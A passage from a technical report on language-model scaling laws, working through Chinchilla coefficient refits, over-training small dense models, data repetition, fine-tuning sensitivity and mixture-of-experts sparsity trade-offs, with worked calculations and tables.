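To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla was also trained with a different optimiser and a slightly different tokenizer, so the new mix of parameters and tokens may not explain the whole gap.

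Chinchilla's extra training tokens clearly made up for having only a quarter of Gopher's parameters. But Gopher was trained on only about one token per parameter, so it had an unusual amount to gain from more text. According to a later refit of the loss formula, limited data added 0.132 to Gopher's loss, while limited size added only 0.050. For Chinchilla, the figures were 0.075 for data and 0.081 for size. It is harder for a small model to match a larger one that has already been trained on plenty of text.

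### Can a 3B model match a 27B one?

Alibaba compared its sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with models including a dense 27B model. Suppose a developer tried to match a dense 27B model with a dense 3B model, using only more training tokens to make up for the smaller size. If the 27B model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla law gives an estimate of how many the 3B model would need.

The published coefficients are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the same for both models, so it cancels out of the comparison.

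- Size terms: 406.4 / (3 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.2436 for the 3B model and 0.1154 for the 27B model. The smaller model has a handicap of 0.1282.
- Data term of the 27B model: 410.7 / (1.5 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.1600.
- Data term the 3B model must reach: 0.1600 − 0.1282 = 0.0318.
- Tokens: (410.7 / 0.0318)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁴, or 480 trillion.

That is 320 times as many tokens as the 27B model used, or 160,000 per parameter. Training the small model on that many tokens would take about 36 times as much compute as training the 27B model.

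Even this estimate is probably too optimistic. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found more precise coefficients in the 2022 paper's source files: *E* = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, with the same *A* and *B*. Rounding β to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens.

They also found that the original fit was poor. They reconstructed the results of 240 training runs from the colours and positions of points in one of the paper's charts, refitted the formula, and obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values.

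The answer for the 3B model depends heavily on the choice of coefficients.

| Coefficients | Handicap of the 3B model | Data term of the 27B model | Tokens the 3B model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 0.128 | 0.160 | 480 trillion |
| 2022, unrounded | 0.130 | 0.139 | 20,600 trillion |
| 2024 refit | 0.130 | 0.073 | No number is enough |

All three sets of coefficients give almost exactly the same handicap for the 3B model. They differ on how much of the 27B model's loss comes from training on only 1.5 trillion tokens, and the 3B model can make up at most that amount by training on more. In the refit, that amount is smaller than the handicap. The 3B model's loss therefore can't fall below 2.061 however many tokens it trains on, while the 27B model's loss is 2.004 after 1.5 trillion.

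The refit is the better guide because it fits the reconstructed data more closely and implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the ratio used to train Chinchilla and with two other methods in the 2022 paper. The original coefficients imply about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues left five outlying runs out of their main fit, but their fit with those runs included also puts the 3B model's floor above the 27B model's loss.

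The disagreement makes little practical difference for the 3B model, because no developer could train on 480 trillion tokens of fresh text either. It matters more for models closer in size to the 27B model. The next table shows how many tokens other small models would need to match it.

| Smaller model | 2022, as published | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5B (one half) | 3.2 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 6.7 trillion |
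| 9B (one third) | 6.2 trillion | 8.1 trillion | 49 trillion |
| 3B (one ninth) | 480 trillion | 20,600 trillion | No number is enough |

A model half the size can catch up under all of these estimates, although by the refit it needs more than twice the compute of the 27B model. For a model one third the size, the estimates range from a long but ordinary training run to one longer than any in this report. The 49 trillion token figure is especially uncertain because, by the refit, no model with fewer than 6.4 billion parameters could ever catch up, and the number of tokens needed changes quickly with model size near that limit.

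The formula also implies a general limit. If the larger model is compute-optimal, its data term is α/β times its size term, and the smallest model that could ever match it has the size

$$\frac{N_{\min}}{N} = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

However many tokens it trains on, a smaller model can't match the larger one if it is below a certain size. That limit is about 15% of the larger model's size by the refit and about 10% by the unrounded 2022 coefficients, whatever the larger model's size. The limit rises if the larger model trains for longer. The 27B model in the example was trained on 56 tokens per parameter, nearly three times the usual 20, so the limit by the refit is 24% of its size.

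A more realistic plan would be to train the 3B model on 36 trillion tokens, the number reported for the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B. According to the refit, it would match a dense model with 5.8 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The 2022 coefficients give an equivalent size of 10 billion parameters unrounded and 13 billion as published. In the previous section, the estimates for a 35B-A3B model ranged from 10 to 22 billion, with the highest assuming training on one trillion tokens. Extra experts seem to help more than extra tokens and take much less training compute, but the sparse model requires storing nearly twelve times as many weights.

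All these figures go beyond the data used to fit the formula, which include no model as large as 27 billion parameters and no run of a trillion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well, but predicts larger runs less accurately the more their compute exceeds that of the runs used to fit it.

The formula also assumes that additional tokens lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the effect of additional tokens depends on the number of parameters. On one full set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to more tokens was 0.88, compared with 1.98 for the Chinchilla form. But for the farthest extrapolations on the same set, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

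The coefficients depend on the data and the training recipe, so values fitted to models from 2022 may not hold for current ones. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for the evaluation organisation METR) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

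### Why developers over-train anyway

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers also have to pay for running the model after training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost to the calculation. They looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the fewest operations in total,

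$$6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}}$$

where *D*_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write for its users. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach the same loss, but saves operations on every token it later processes.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model and expects users to need 2 trillion tokens. A 7B model trained on more data can match that quality, and it processes those tokens with 2.8 × 10²² operations instead of 5.2 × 10²². Its longer training takes an extra 0.7 × 10²² operations, so total compute falls by 1.7 × 10²², or 17%. When expected demand is higher, it is worth shrinking the model further and training it on even more data. For the quality of a 30B model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6B model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces total compute by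 28%.

Training a smaller model on more tokens can save a much larger share of money than of operations. A model generates its answers one token at a time, which leaves most of the hardware's arithmetic capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that hardware runs at 50% of its capacity during training but at 1% when generating answers. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70B model needs 1.3% more operations than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but under these assumptions it costs 36% more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

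These calculations use the 2022 coefficients, but most of the recommended models are around half the size of the original. With every set of coefficients, extra training tokens can make up for that reduction in parameters, so over-training can be sensible even if a 3B model can never match a 27B one.

Developers have gone well beyond these ratios. Sardana and colleagues list Meta's small Llama models, whose training token counts grew fifteenfold over three generations. Huber and colleagues and the Marin project also used far more than 20 tokens per parameter to train the dense models compared in the previous section.

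| Dense model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | about 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | about 290 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Huber and colleagues' 1.5B model (2025) | about 1.3 trillion | about 870 |
| Marin's 1B model | 2 trillion | about 2,000 |

To find out whether small models keep improving at such ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss kept falling throughout, and the average score on a broad set of benchmarks improved with it. Only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones stopped at 1,000 or earlier.

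The researchers took this as a lack of evidence for a "critical size", an idea they attribute to a 2023 analysis by De Vries. He put that size at about 30% of a compute-optimal model's and argued that no model below it could match the compute-optimal one, however many tokens it was trained on. But a model can keep improving while its loss approaches a floor. At 10,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 150 million parameters has seen 1.5 trillion tokens. Under the 2024 refit, which includes such a floor, its loss should still fall by about 0.016 when the number of tokens doubles. The experiment shows that over-training still helps at extreme ratios, but not that a small model can eventually match any larger one.

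Sardana and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula overestimated the benefit of longer training when they fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. With those coefficients, the 3B model in the example would need a few tens of trillions of tokens to match the 27B model, but with the coefficients fitted to all 47 runs, no number of tokens would be enough. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, based on different models and text, gives the same result. However, neither of Sardana and colleagues' sets of coefficients fitted the longest runs of their smallest model well, and a 27B model is far larger than any they trained.

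### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new, but a small model that needs many times more tokens may have to train on the same text repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much repeated text helps by training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes through their data.

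A few passes did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion unique tokens four times ended with only 0.5% higher loss than one that read 178 billion unique tokens once. For more passes, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced *D* in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of tokens,

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The constant *R*\*, which they estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses its value.

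| Passes through the text | Effective tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × *U* |
| 4 | 3.7 × *U* |
| 16 | 10.5 × *U* |
| 40 | 14.9 × *U* |
| Unlimited | 16 × *U* |

Four passes over the same text are therefore worth nearly as much as one pass over four times as much text, and sixteen passes are worth about two thirds as much as one pass over sixteen times as much. No number of passes is worth more than one pass over sixteen times as much text. The formula may still overstate the value of repeated passes, because it does not allow for models getting worse, as some that trained for 44 passes did partway through.

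The 3B model needs even more training to match the 27B model if its data has to be repeated. Under the most favourable coefficients, it would need 480 trillion fresh tokens. A developer with only 36 trillion unique tokens would have to make about 27 passes over them, processing 970 trillion tokens in total and using more than 70 times the compute of the 27B model's run.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that when a model has little unique text, extra parameters lose their value even faster than repeated tokens. With 25 billion unique tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, the best model according to their scaling law had 27% fewer parameters than the best according to the Chinchilla law. It made more passes through the text and reached a lower loss. A developer with more compute but no more text should therefore increase both the parameters and the number of passes, but the passes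 slightly faster.

The ceiling may also depend on the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn to restore missing tokens. It finds that diffusion models do better when data is scarce.

### Over-trained models can be harder to fine-tune

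Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, for instance to follow instructions, and this can undo some of the benefit of a long pretraining run. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same fine-tuning to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters.

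Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more tokens. After fine-tuning on instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on several tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

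The checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate, the size of each update, was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights. The noise raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. As pretraining increased, the loss after adding noise first fell, then rose once this growing sensitivity outweighed the gain from further pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

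A lower learning rate in fine-tuning limits the damage, but it can also keep the model from learning the new task well. Even with the best learning rate for each task, very long pretraining still hurt performance on some tasks. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of learning rates in this effect.

It is unclear how much this matters for larger models. The effect appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the effect depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, it would appear at about 7.5 trillion tokens in a 3B model and about 17 trillion in a 7B model. These estimates don't apply if the threshold depends on something else, such as the fine-tuning method.

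### Knowledge benefits more from parameters, code from data

The loss in the Chinchilla law is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide differences between skills. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked separately for the best mix of parameters and tokens for factual questions and for code. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and measured the loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets.

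At a given compute budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on fewer tokens than the overall loss would suggest, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more. The pattern held in datasets the researchers set aside to check their hypothesis.

The training text could have caused this difference, since it contained about 58% knowledge-rich documents and only 20% code, so Roberts and colleagues varied these shares at the smallest budget. For both skills, a larger share of relevant text shifted the best balance between parameters and tokens towards more parameters. At equal shares, though, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code. The best sizes were the same only when the training text had about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more capacity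 to memorise them.

If this holds for larger models, an over-trained small model should come closer to a large one in programming than in factual recall. The evidence is indirect, because Roberts and colleagues compared models at equal compute and did not train small ones for as long as developers now do. They also used code to represent reasoning and acknowledge that the results may differ for other kinds of reasoning.

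They also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the text used to measure the loss, which affects the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At the smallest budget, switching that text between collections of web pages and code changed the best model size by more than 30%, with the same training data. At the three largest budgets, the change was smaller but still above 10%. Two models with the same loss on web pages can therefore differ in how well they predict code.

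## How does sparse routing change the best mix of parameters and tokens?

With a fixed amount of training compute, a dense model with more parameters must train on fewer tokens. Sparse routing loosens this trade-off because only the active parameters add to the training compute. A developer can activate fewer parameters, use the saved compute to train on more text, and keep or even increase the total parameter count by adding experts that are idle for most tokens.

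The invented 35B-A3B model from the first section runs 8 of 250 experts in each layer and trains on one trillion tokens. Redesigning it to run 4 of 500 experts per layer would raise its total parameters from 35 billion to 68 billion but cut its active parameters from 3 billion to 2.5 billion. With the same compute, the larger model could then train on more text, 1.2 trillion tokens.

However, each expert in the redesign learns from less text. If the router distributes tokens evenly, each expert processes 32 billion tokens in the original model and fewer than 10 billion in the redesign. The redesign has a lower loss only if the extra capacity and text outweigh the smaller active size and each expert's reduced training. We assume for now that the developer can store as many parameters as they like.

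### Loss at a fixed compute budget

Abnar and colleagues measured this trade-off at five budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations. At each budget they trained models of many total sizes, with 0% to 98% of the experts inactive, and gave each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. The text came from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. They tuned the learning rate and load-balancing setting but kept the batch size fixed.

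A smooth surface fitted for each compute budget gives the loss for any combination of total size and sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive. At a given sparsity, the loss first falls and then rises as models get larger, as it does for dense models. As sparsity rises, the best model has more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss.

This pattern held at all five budgets, and sparsity lowered the loss about as much at the largest budget as at the smallest. The pattern also appeared when the researchers fitted a separate curve to each level of sparsity, so it was not an artifact of the shape of the fitted surface. With no limit on total size, they found no point at which further sparsity stopped helping.

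### The extended loss formula

Abnar and colleagues then added sparsity to the Chinchilla law. Written with *A* for the active share of experts, their formula is

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{A^{\lambda}} + \frac{d}{A^{\delta}N^{\gamma}} + e$$

- *a*/*N*^α is the size term, with *a* = 16,612.5 and α = 0.5962. Idle experts count in full here.
- *b*/*D*^β is the data term, with *b* = 5,455.67 and β = 0.3954.
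- *c*/*A*^λ depends on sparsity alone. Because λ is negative, at −0.1666, the term shrinks as more experts are inactive. With *c* = 0.4598, it is 0.46 for a dense model and 0.28 when 95% of the experts are inactive.
- *d*/(*A*^δ *N*^γ) is roughly a penalty for a small active size. The exponents are nearly equal, at 0.1603 and 0.1595, so the denominator is close to the number of active parameters raised to the power of 0.16. The constant *d* is 17.26.
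- *e* is the loss of an ideal predictor, here 0.94.

The next table shows the best model at three levels of sparsity for a budget of 10²⁰ operations, calculated from these coefficients. The calculation assumes that the active share of experts equals the active share of all parameters, which is only roughly true.

| Inactive experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
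|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 0.64B | 0.64B | 26 billion | 2.59 |
| 75% | 1.8B | 0.46B | 36 billion | 2.44 |
| 95% | 7.3B | 0.37B | 45 billion | 2.32 |

The loss falls by 0.27 from the first row to the last. The extra tokens lower it by 0.08, the larger total size by 0.07 and the sparsity term by 0.18, while the smaller active size raises it by 0.06. Extra tokens therefore provide a substantial part of the benefit of sparse routing, but not most of it. By the same formula, a dense model would need nearly seven times the compute to reach a loss of 2.32, an efficiency leverage of about seven.

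A sparse model has two ratios of tokens to parameters, one for active parameters and one for total parameters. The best dense model in the table trains on about 41 tokens per parameter. The sparsest trains on about 124 per active parameter but only six per total parameter, so applying a rule of thumb for dense models requires deciding which count to use.

The formula is less reliable outside the range of the data used to fit it. Abnar and colleagues estimated its coefficients without any of the models that had 98% of experts inactive, then used it to predict those models' loss. It explained 99% of the variation in loss among the models used for fitting, but only 68% among those held out.

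The sparsity term also stays the same however large the model is and however long it trains, which implies that a dense model with unlimited parameters and text would still have a loss 0.18 higher than a model with 95% of its experts inactive. That is implausible, because a dense model should be able to learn whatever a sparse one can. The term probably describes a real benefit at the sizes tested, but it can't be right as parameters and text grow without bound.

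### Why an earlier study found a fading advantage

Researchers at DeepMind had reached a less favourable conclusion about large models in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022). They trained 168 models with up to 200 billion total parameters, including dense ones for comparison. In the sparse models, every other feed-forward layer had between 2 and 512 experts, one of which ran on each token. They trained all the models on 130 billion tokens, whatever their size.

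They compared three ways of choosing the expert. One used a learned router with a procedure that balances the load. Another trained the router by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that led to good predictions. The simplest assigned each token to an expert by a fixed rule, with no learning at all. The balanced router did best overall, but the same formula described all three:

$$\log L = a \log N + b \log \hat{E} + c \log N \log \hat{E} + d$$

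Here *N* is the size of the dense model to which the researchers added experts, so it roughly equals the active size. *Ê* is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off at both ends of the range. For the balanced router, *a* is −0.082, *b* is −0.108 and *c* is 0.009.

The third term reduces the benefit of extra experts as the model grows. At a given size, the benefit depends on *b* + *c* log *N*. With logarithms to base 10, this sum is −0.036 for 100 million parameters, so a tenfold increase in *Ê* lowers the loss by 8%. For 10 billion parameters, the same increase lowers it by 4%. At about a trillion, the sum reaches zero and extra experts no longer lower the loss. Clark and colleagues put this cut-off at 937 billion parameters for the balanced router, 85 billion for the one trained by reinforcement learning, and 83 billion for the fixed rule.

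The published coefficients also give the equivalent dense size for models with 64 experts.

| Active parameters | Equivalent dense size | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | about 0.46B | 1,300 |
| 1B | about 3.1B | 130 |
| 10B | about 21B | 13 |
| 100B | about 150B | 1.3 |
| 1T | about 1T | 0.13 |

The gain shrinks from 4.6 times the active size to nothing, but the amount of text per parameter shrinks even faster, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of less text per parameter. The last three rows are also extrapolations beyond the models that the team trained, and nobody would train a trillion-parameter model on 130 billion tokens.

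Clark and colleagues were more careful than later summaries suggest. They stated that their numbers hold only for 130 billion tokens and that the cut-off should rise with more training data. They also recommended routing for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters. They and later researchers agree that sparse models are worth training, but disagree about whether the advantage has to fade as models grow.

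### How well the reply holds up

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) blamed the fading on the earlier work's choices to train every model on the same amount of text and to make every expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer. They varied the size of the experts in more than 100 experiments, using models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and 16 to 130 billion training tokens. In most of the sparse models, the expert layers held 64 times as many weights as they used for each token.

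Their formula for sparse models is the Chinchilla law with a correction for granularity, *G*, which they define as the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by that of an expert:

$$L = \frac{a + g/G^{\gamma}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c$$

The data term was 30.8/*D*^0.147 for sparse models and 26.7/*D*^0.127 for dense ones. The larger exponent means sparse models gain more from additional text. Krajewski and colleagues concluded that a sparse model needs longer training to become competitive and then improves faster. If the number of tokens stays fixed while models grow, both kinds are badly under-trained and the dense model performs better, which would explain the earlier result.

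When they instead gave each kind of model its best mix of parameters and tokens, the sparse model's advantage grew with compute. According to their scaling law, a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ operations, and more than 40 times as much to match one trained with more than 10²⁵.

The reply's main point is well supported. The same explanation fits the experiments of Artetxe and colleagues, who also kept the amount of text fixed and saw the advantage fade. The advantage did not fade in studies where the amount of text grew with the budget. Abnar and colleagues saw no weakening over a 33-fold range of compute, and Tian and colleagues found a modest increase in their work on efficiency leverage.

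However, the fitted formula doesn't reproduce the result it is supposed to explain. At 130 billion tokens, the data term is 0.72 for sparse models and 1.04 for dense ones, an advantage of 0.32 for the sparse models. Dense models have the better exponent for size, but at equal active size this gains them at most about 0.05, even if the experts are as large as ordinary feed-forward layers. By these coefficients, a sparse model trained on 130 billion tokens should beat the dense one at every size, with no cut-off. Under-training remains the most likely explanation for the fading, but the evidence for it comes from comparing studies rather than from this formula.

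The size of the claimed saving is also doubtful. With one expert in 64 active and a budget of 10²⁰ operations, Abnar and colleagues' formula gives a saving of about 11 times and the efficiency leverage formula gives 5.5, both well below the claimed 20. The figure of 40 depends on extrapolating much further, to 10²⁵ operations. Even a run with the largest model and the most text in Krajewski and colleagues' experiments would take only about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

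### Is there a best level of sparsity?

Later studies varied more design features, and some report a best value where Abnar and colleagues found none. The researchers held different things fixed, which helps explain the difference.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent. They varied total size, active size, the number of training tokens, the number of active experts and the proportion of those experts that are shared. They fitted a formula to models with up to 3.4 billion total parameters, trained on up to 50 billion tokens, and it also made good predictions for models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that the best number of active experts was about seven, regardless of model size.

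Zhao and colleagues also found that the best share of parameters to activate falls from 43% for a model with about 20 billion total parameters to 20% for one with a trillion. Most current models are far sparser. The best shares are this high because they kept the total size and the number of tokens fixed and did not account for the extra compute that activating more parameters requires. Beyond the best share, the loss rises again because they enlarged the active part by making the experts bigger and fewer, which gives the router fewer experts to choose from.

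To account for compute, they also looked for the point at which activating another 1% of the total parameters lowers the loss by less than 0.005. This gave a "practical" active share of 5% to 9%, but the range depends on the threshold and rises to 11% to 22% with a threshold of 0.001.

If the active parameters and tokens are fixed instead, and only the total size can grow, Zhao and colleagues' formula has no optimum, because every term that contains the total size shrinks as that size increases. For a model with 3 billion active parameters, going from 35 billion to 350 billion total parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.057, and a further tenfold increase lowers it by 0.030. This matches Abnar and colleagues' conclusion that adding idle experts always helps, but by less and less.

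Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, report a different kind of optimum, the ratio of total to active parameters. They trained more than 670 models with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Loss was lowest in models with 18 to 25 times as many total parameters as active ones, and it barely changed within that range. Every model had 288 experts per sparse layer and ran eight of them plus a shared one, so the result doesn't establish a limit on sparsity.

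The models differed in how their active weights were divided between the experts and the rest of the model. In that design, a ratio of 18 total parameters per active parameter puts 55% of the active weights in the experts, and a ratio of 25 puts 77% there. The result is evidence against putting nearly all the active weights in either the experts or the attention and dense layers. It gives no information about whether 500 experts would be better than 288.

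In Wan and colleagues' sparse models, ten times the compute is best spent on about 3.5 times as many operations per token and 2.9 times as many tokens. That is close to the even split Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for dense models. Sparse routing therefore seems to change the best mix at a given budget more than it changes how that mix should shift as the budget grows.

A theoretical result also supports this. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives upper bounds on the error of an idealised sparse model. Measured against active parameters, these bounds improve at the same rate as those for dense networks, but routing adds a term that grows slowly with the number of experts. The bounds are worst-case, so real models can do better if their experts specialise.

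The studies disagree on the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters at budgets around 10²⁰ operations. For a budget of 10²⁰, Wan and colleagues' law gives about 31 billion tokens and at most 0.54 billion active parameters, or at least 56 tokens per active parameter. Abnar and colleagues' formula gives 124 when 95% of experts are inactive. For about twice that budget, Krajewski and colleagues recommend 29 billion tokens and 1 billion active parameters, or 29 tokens per active parameter.

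Krajewski and colleagues' coefficients imply that the best active size is about the same for sparse and dense models, so almost all of the gain comes from inactive experts and none from extra text. Abnar and colleagues found that the best active size is smaller for sparse models, and their result deserves more weight because they tested seven levels of sparsity at each compute budget. But there is still no rule for sparse models like the dense-model rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and a rule fitted to one design may not suit another.

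### How training settings can decide the answer

The Ant Group team that developed the efficiency leverage formula had found that sparse and dense models need different training settings for a fair comparison. Its later paper, *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured how the best settings change with sparsity, using 1,800 training runs on about 20 trillion tokens in total. The models had 10 to 324 million active parameters and up to 6 billion total parameters, not counting embeddings. Some were dense, and others activated a quarter, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of their experts.

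For each combination of size, text and sparsity, the team searched a grid of learning rates and batch sizes, the batch size being the number of tokens processed before each update of the weights. The best values followed two simple laws:

$$\eta^* = 0.8343\, C^{-0.1385} A^{0.1361}, \qquad B^* = 6.4765\, D^{0.5181} A^{-0.0841}$$

Here η\* is the best learning rate, *B*\* the best batch size in tokens, and *A* the active share of experts. A model with one expert in 64 active should use a learning rate 43% lower and a batch 42% larger than a dense model with the same compute and number of tokens.

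Each expert's updates are noisier because it receives only a fraction *A* of every batch. The best batch size does not grow enough to remove that noise, which probably explains why smaller update steps also work better.

The researchers tested the laws on a model with 12 billion total parameters and one expert in 64 active, which was sparser than any model they had used for the fit. They fixed the predictions before looking at the results. Settings from two published laws that ignore sparsity gave a loss 0.7% to 0.9% higher, and refitting those laws to the team's own data cut the gap to 0.1%. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the smallest differences may be noise.

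Differences of this size are too small to cancel the advantage of sparse models over dense ones. By Abnar and colleagues' formula, about 17% more compute would make up for a loss 0.9% too high at 10²⁰ operations, while a dense model would need several times as much compute. But differences of this size can change which level of sparsity appears best. For a model with 30 billion total parameters trained on a trillion tokens, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives a loss only 0.3% higher with 21% of parameters active than with 40%, the supposed best value.

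Zhao and colleagues list a single learning rate and batch size for models with 247 million to 4 billion total parameters. If those settings suited the less sparse designs better, they would have made the best active share look higher than it is. Abnar and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each model but not the batch size. Since sparser models do best with larger batches, the experiments may slightly understate the benefit of extreme sparsity. Tian and colleagues' 1,800 runs don't establish which level of sparsity is best, because they were designed to find the best settings at each level.

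## Can a sparse model beat a dense one of the same total size?

A sparse model can beat a dense one with the same total parameters and training compute. Two teams have shown this for models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Both trained the sparse model on more tokens than the dense one, up to about five times as many. The dense model does better when the two train on the same number of tokens, and probably also when both train for a very long time.

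Equal total size is the hardest comparison for a sparse model. In other comparisons its idle experts give it extra storage, but here the dense model has just as many weights and applies all of them to every token. The sparse model still has only two advantages. Its router can select the weights that suit each token, and each training step takes less compute, so it can train on more text with the same total compute.

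### One law for dense and sparse models

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters on filtered educational web pages. The sparse ones had 2 to 32 full-sized experts per layer and ran one of them on each token. The researchers fitted a single formula to all the models, dense ones included:

$$L = \frac{A_E}{N_a^{\,p_E}} + \frac{B_E}{D^{\,q_E}} + c$$

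This is the Chinchilla law applied to active parameters, except that the four quantities marked *E* change with the number of experts. *A* and *B* follow power laws in that number, and the exponents *p* and *q* change in proportion to its logarithm, after an adjustment like Clark and colleagues'.

- Dense: *L* = 30.36/*Nₐ*^0.1817 + 53.98/*D*^0.1965 + 1.364
- Four experts: *L* = 24.85/*Nₐ*^0.1731 + 87.70/*D*^0.2192 + 1.364

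The exponent on *D* rises with the number of experts, reaching 0.265 with 32 experts, so models with more experts gain more from additional text. The best learning rate also depends on the number of experts. In the team's tests, it was about 40% lower with eight experts than in a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and the team set it accordingly in the main experiments.

With no limit on total size, the law favours more experts, fewer active parameters and more tokens.

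| Compute (operations) | Experts | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7B | 9.7 billion |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 0.99B | 17 billion |
| 10²⁰ | 32 | 0.67B | 24.9 billion |
| 10²² | 1 (dense) | 18.8B | 88.6 billion |
| 10²² | 8 | 14.4B | 115.8 billion |
| 10²² | 32 | 12.2B | 136.9 billion |

The 32-expert model in the third row stores about 12 billion parameters, seven times as many as the dense model it beats. To compare models of equal total size, Ludziejewski and colleagues trained three with about 1.1 billion parameters each. One was dense, one had two experts and 709 million active parameters, and one had four experts and 426 million active. At equal compute, both sparse models reached a lower loss than the dense one over a range of training lengths.

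Under the law, the four-expert model's advantage comes from training on more tokens with the same compute. If the dense model trains on 8 billion tokens, the same compute can train the four-expert model on 20.7 billion.

- Size terms: 0.691 for the dense model and 0.797 for the sparse one, a handicap of 0.106.
- Data terms: 0.611 for the dense model and 0.481 for the sparse one, an advantage of 0.131.
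- Result: the sparse model's loss is lower by about 0.024.

The extra text more than makes up for the smaller active size, but the gain is modest.

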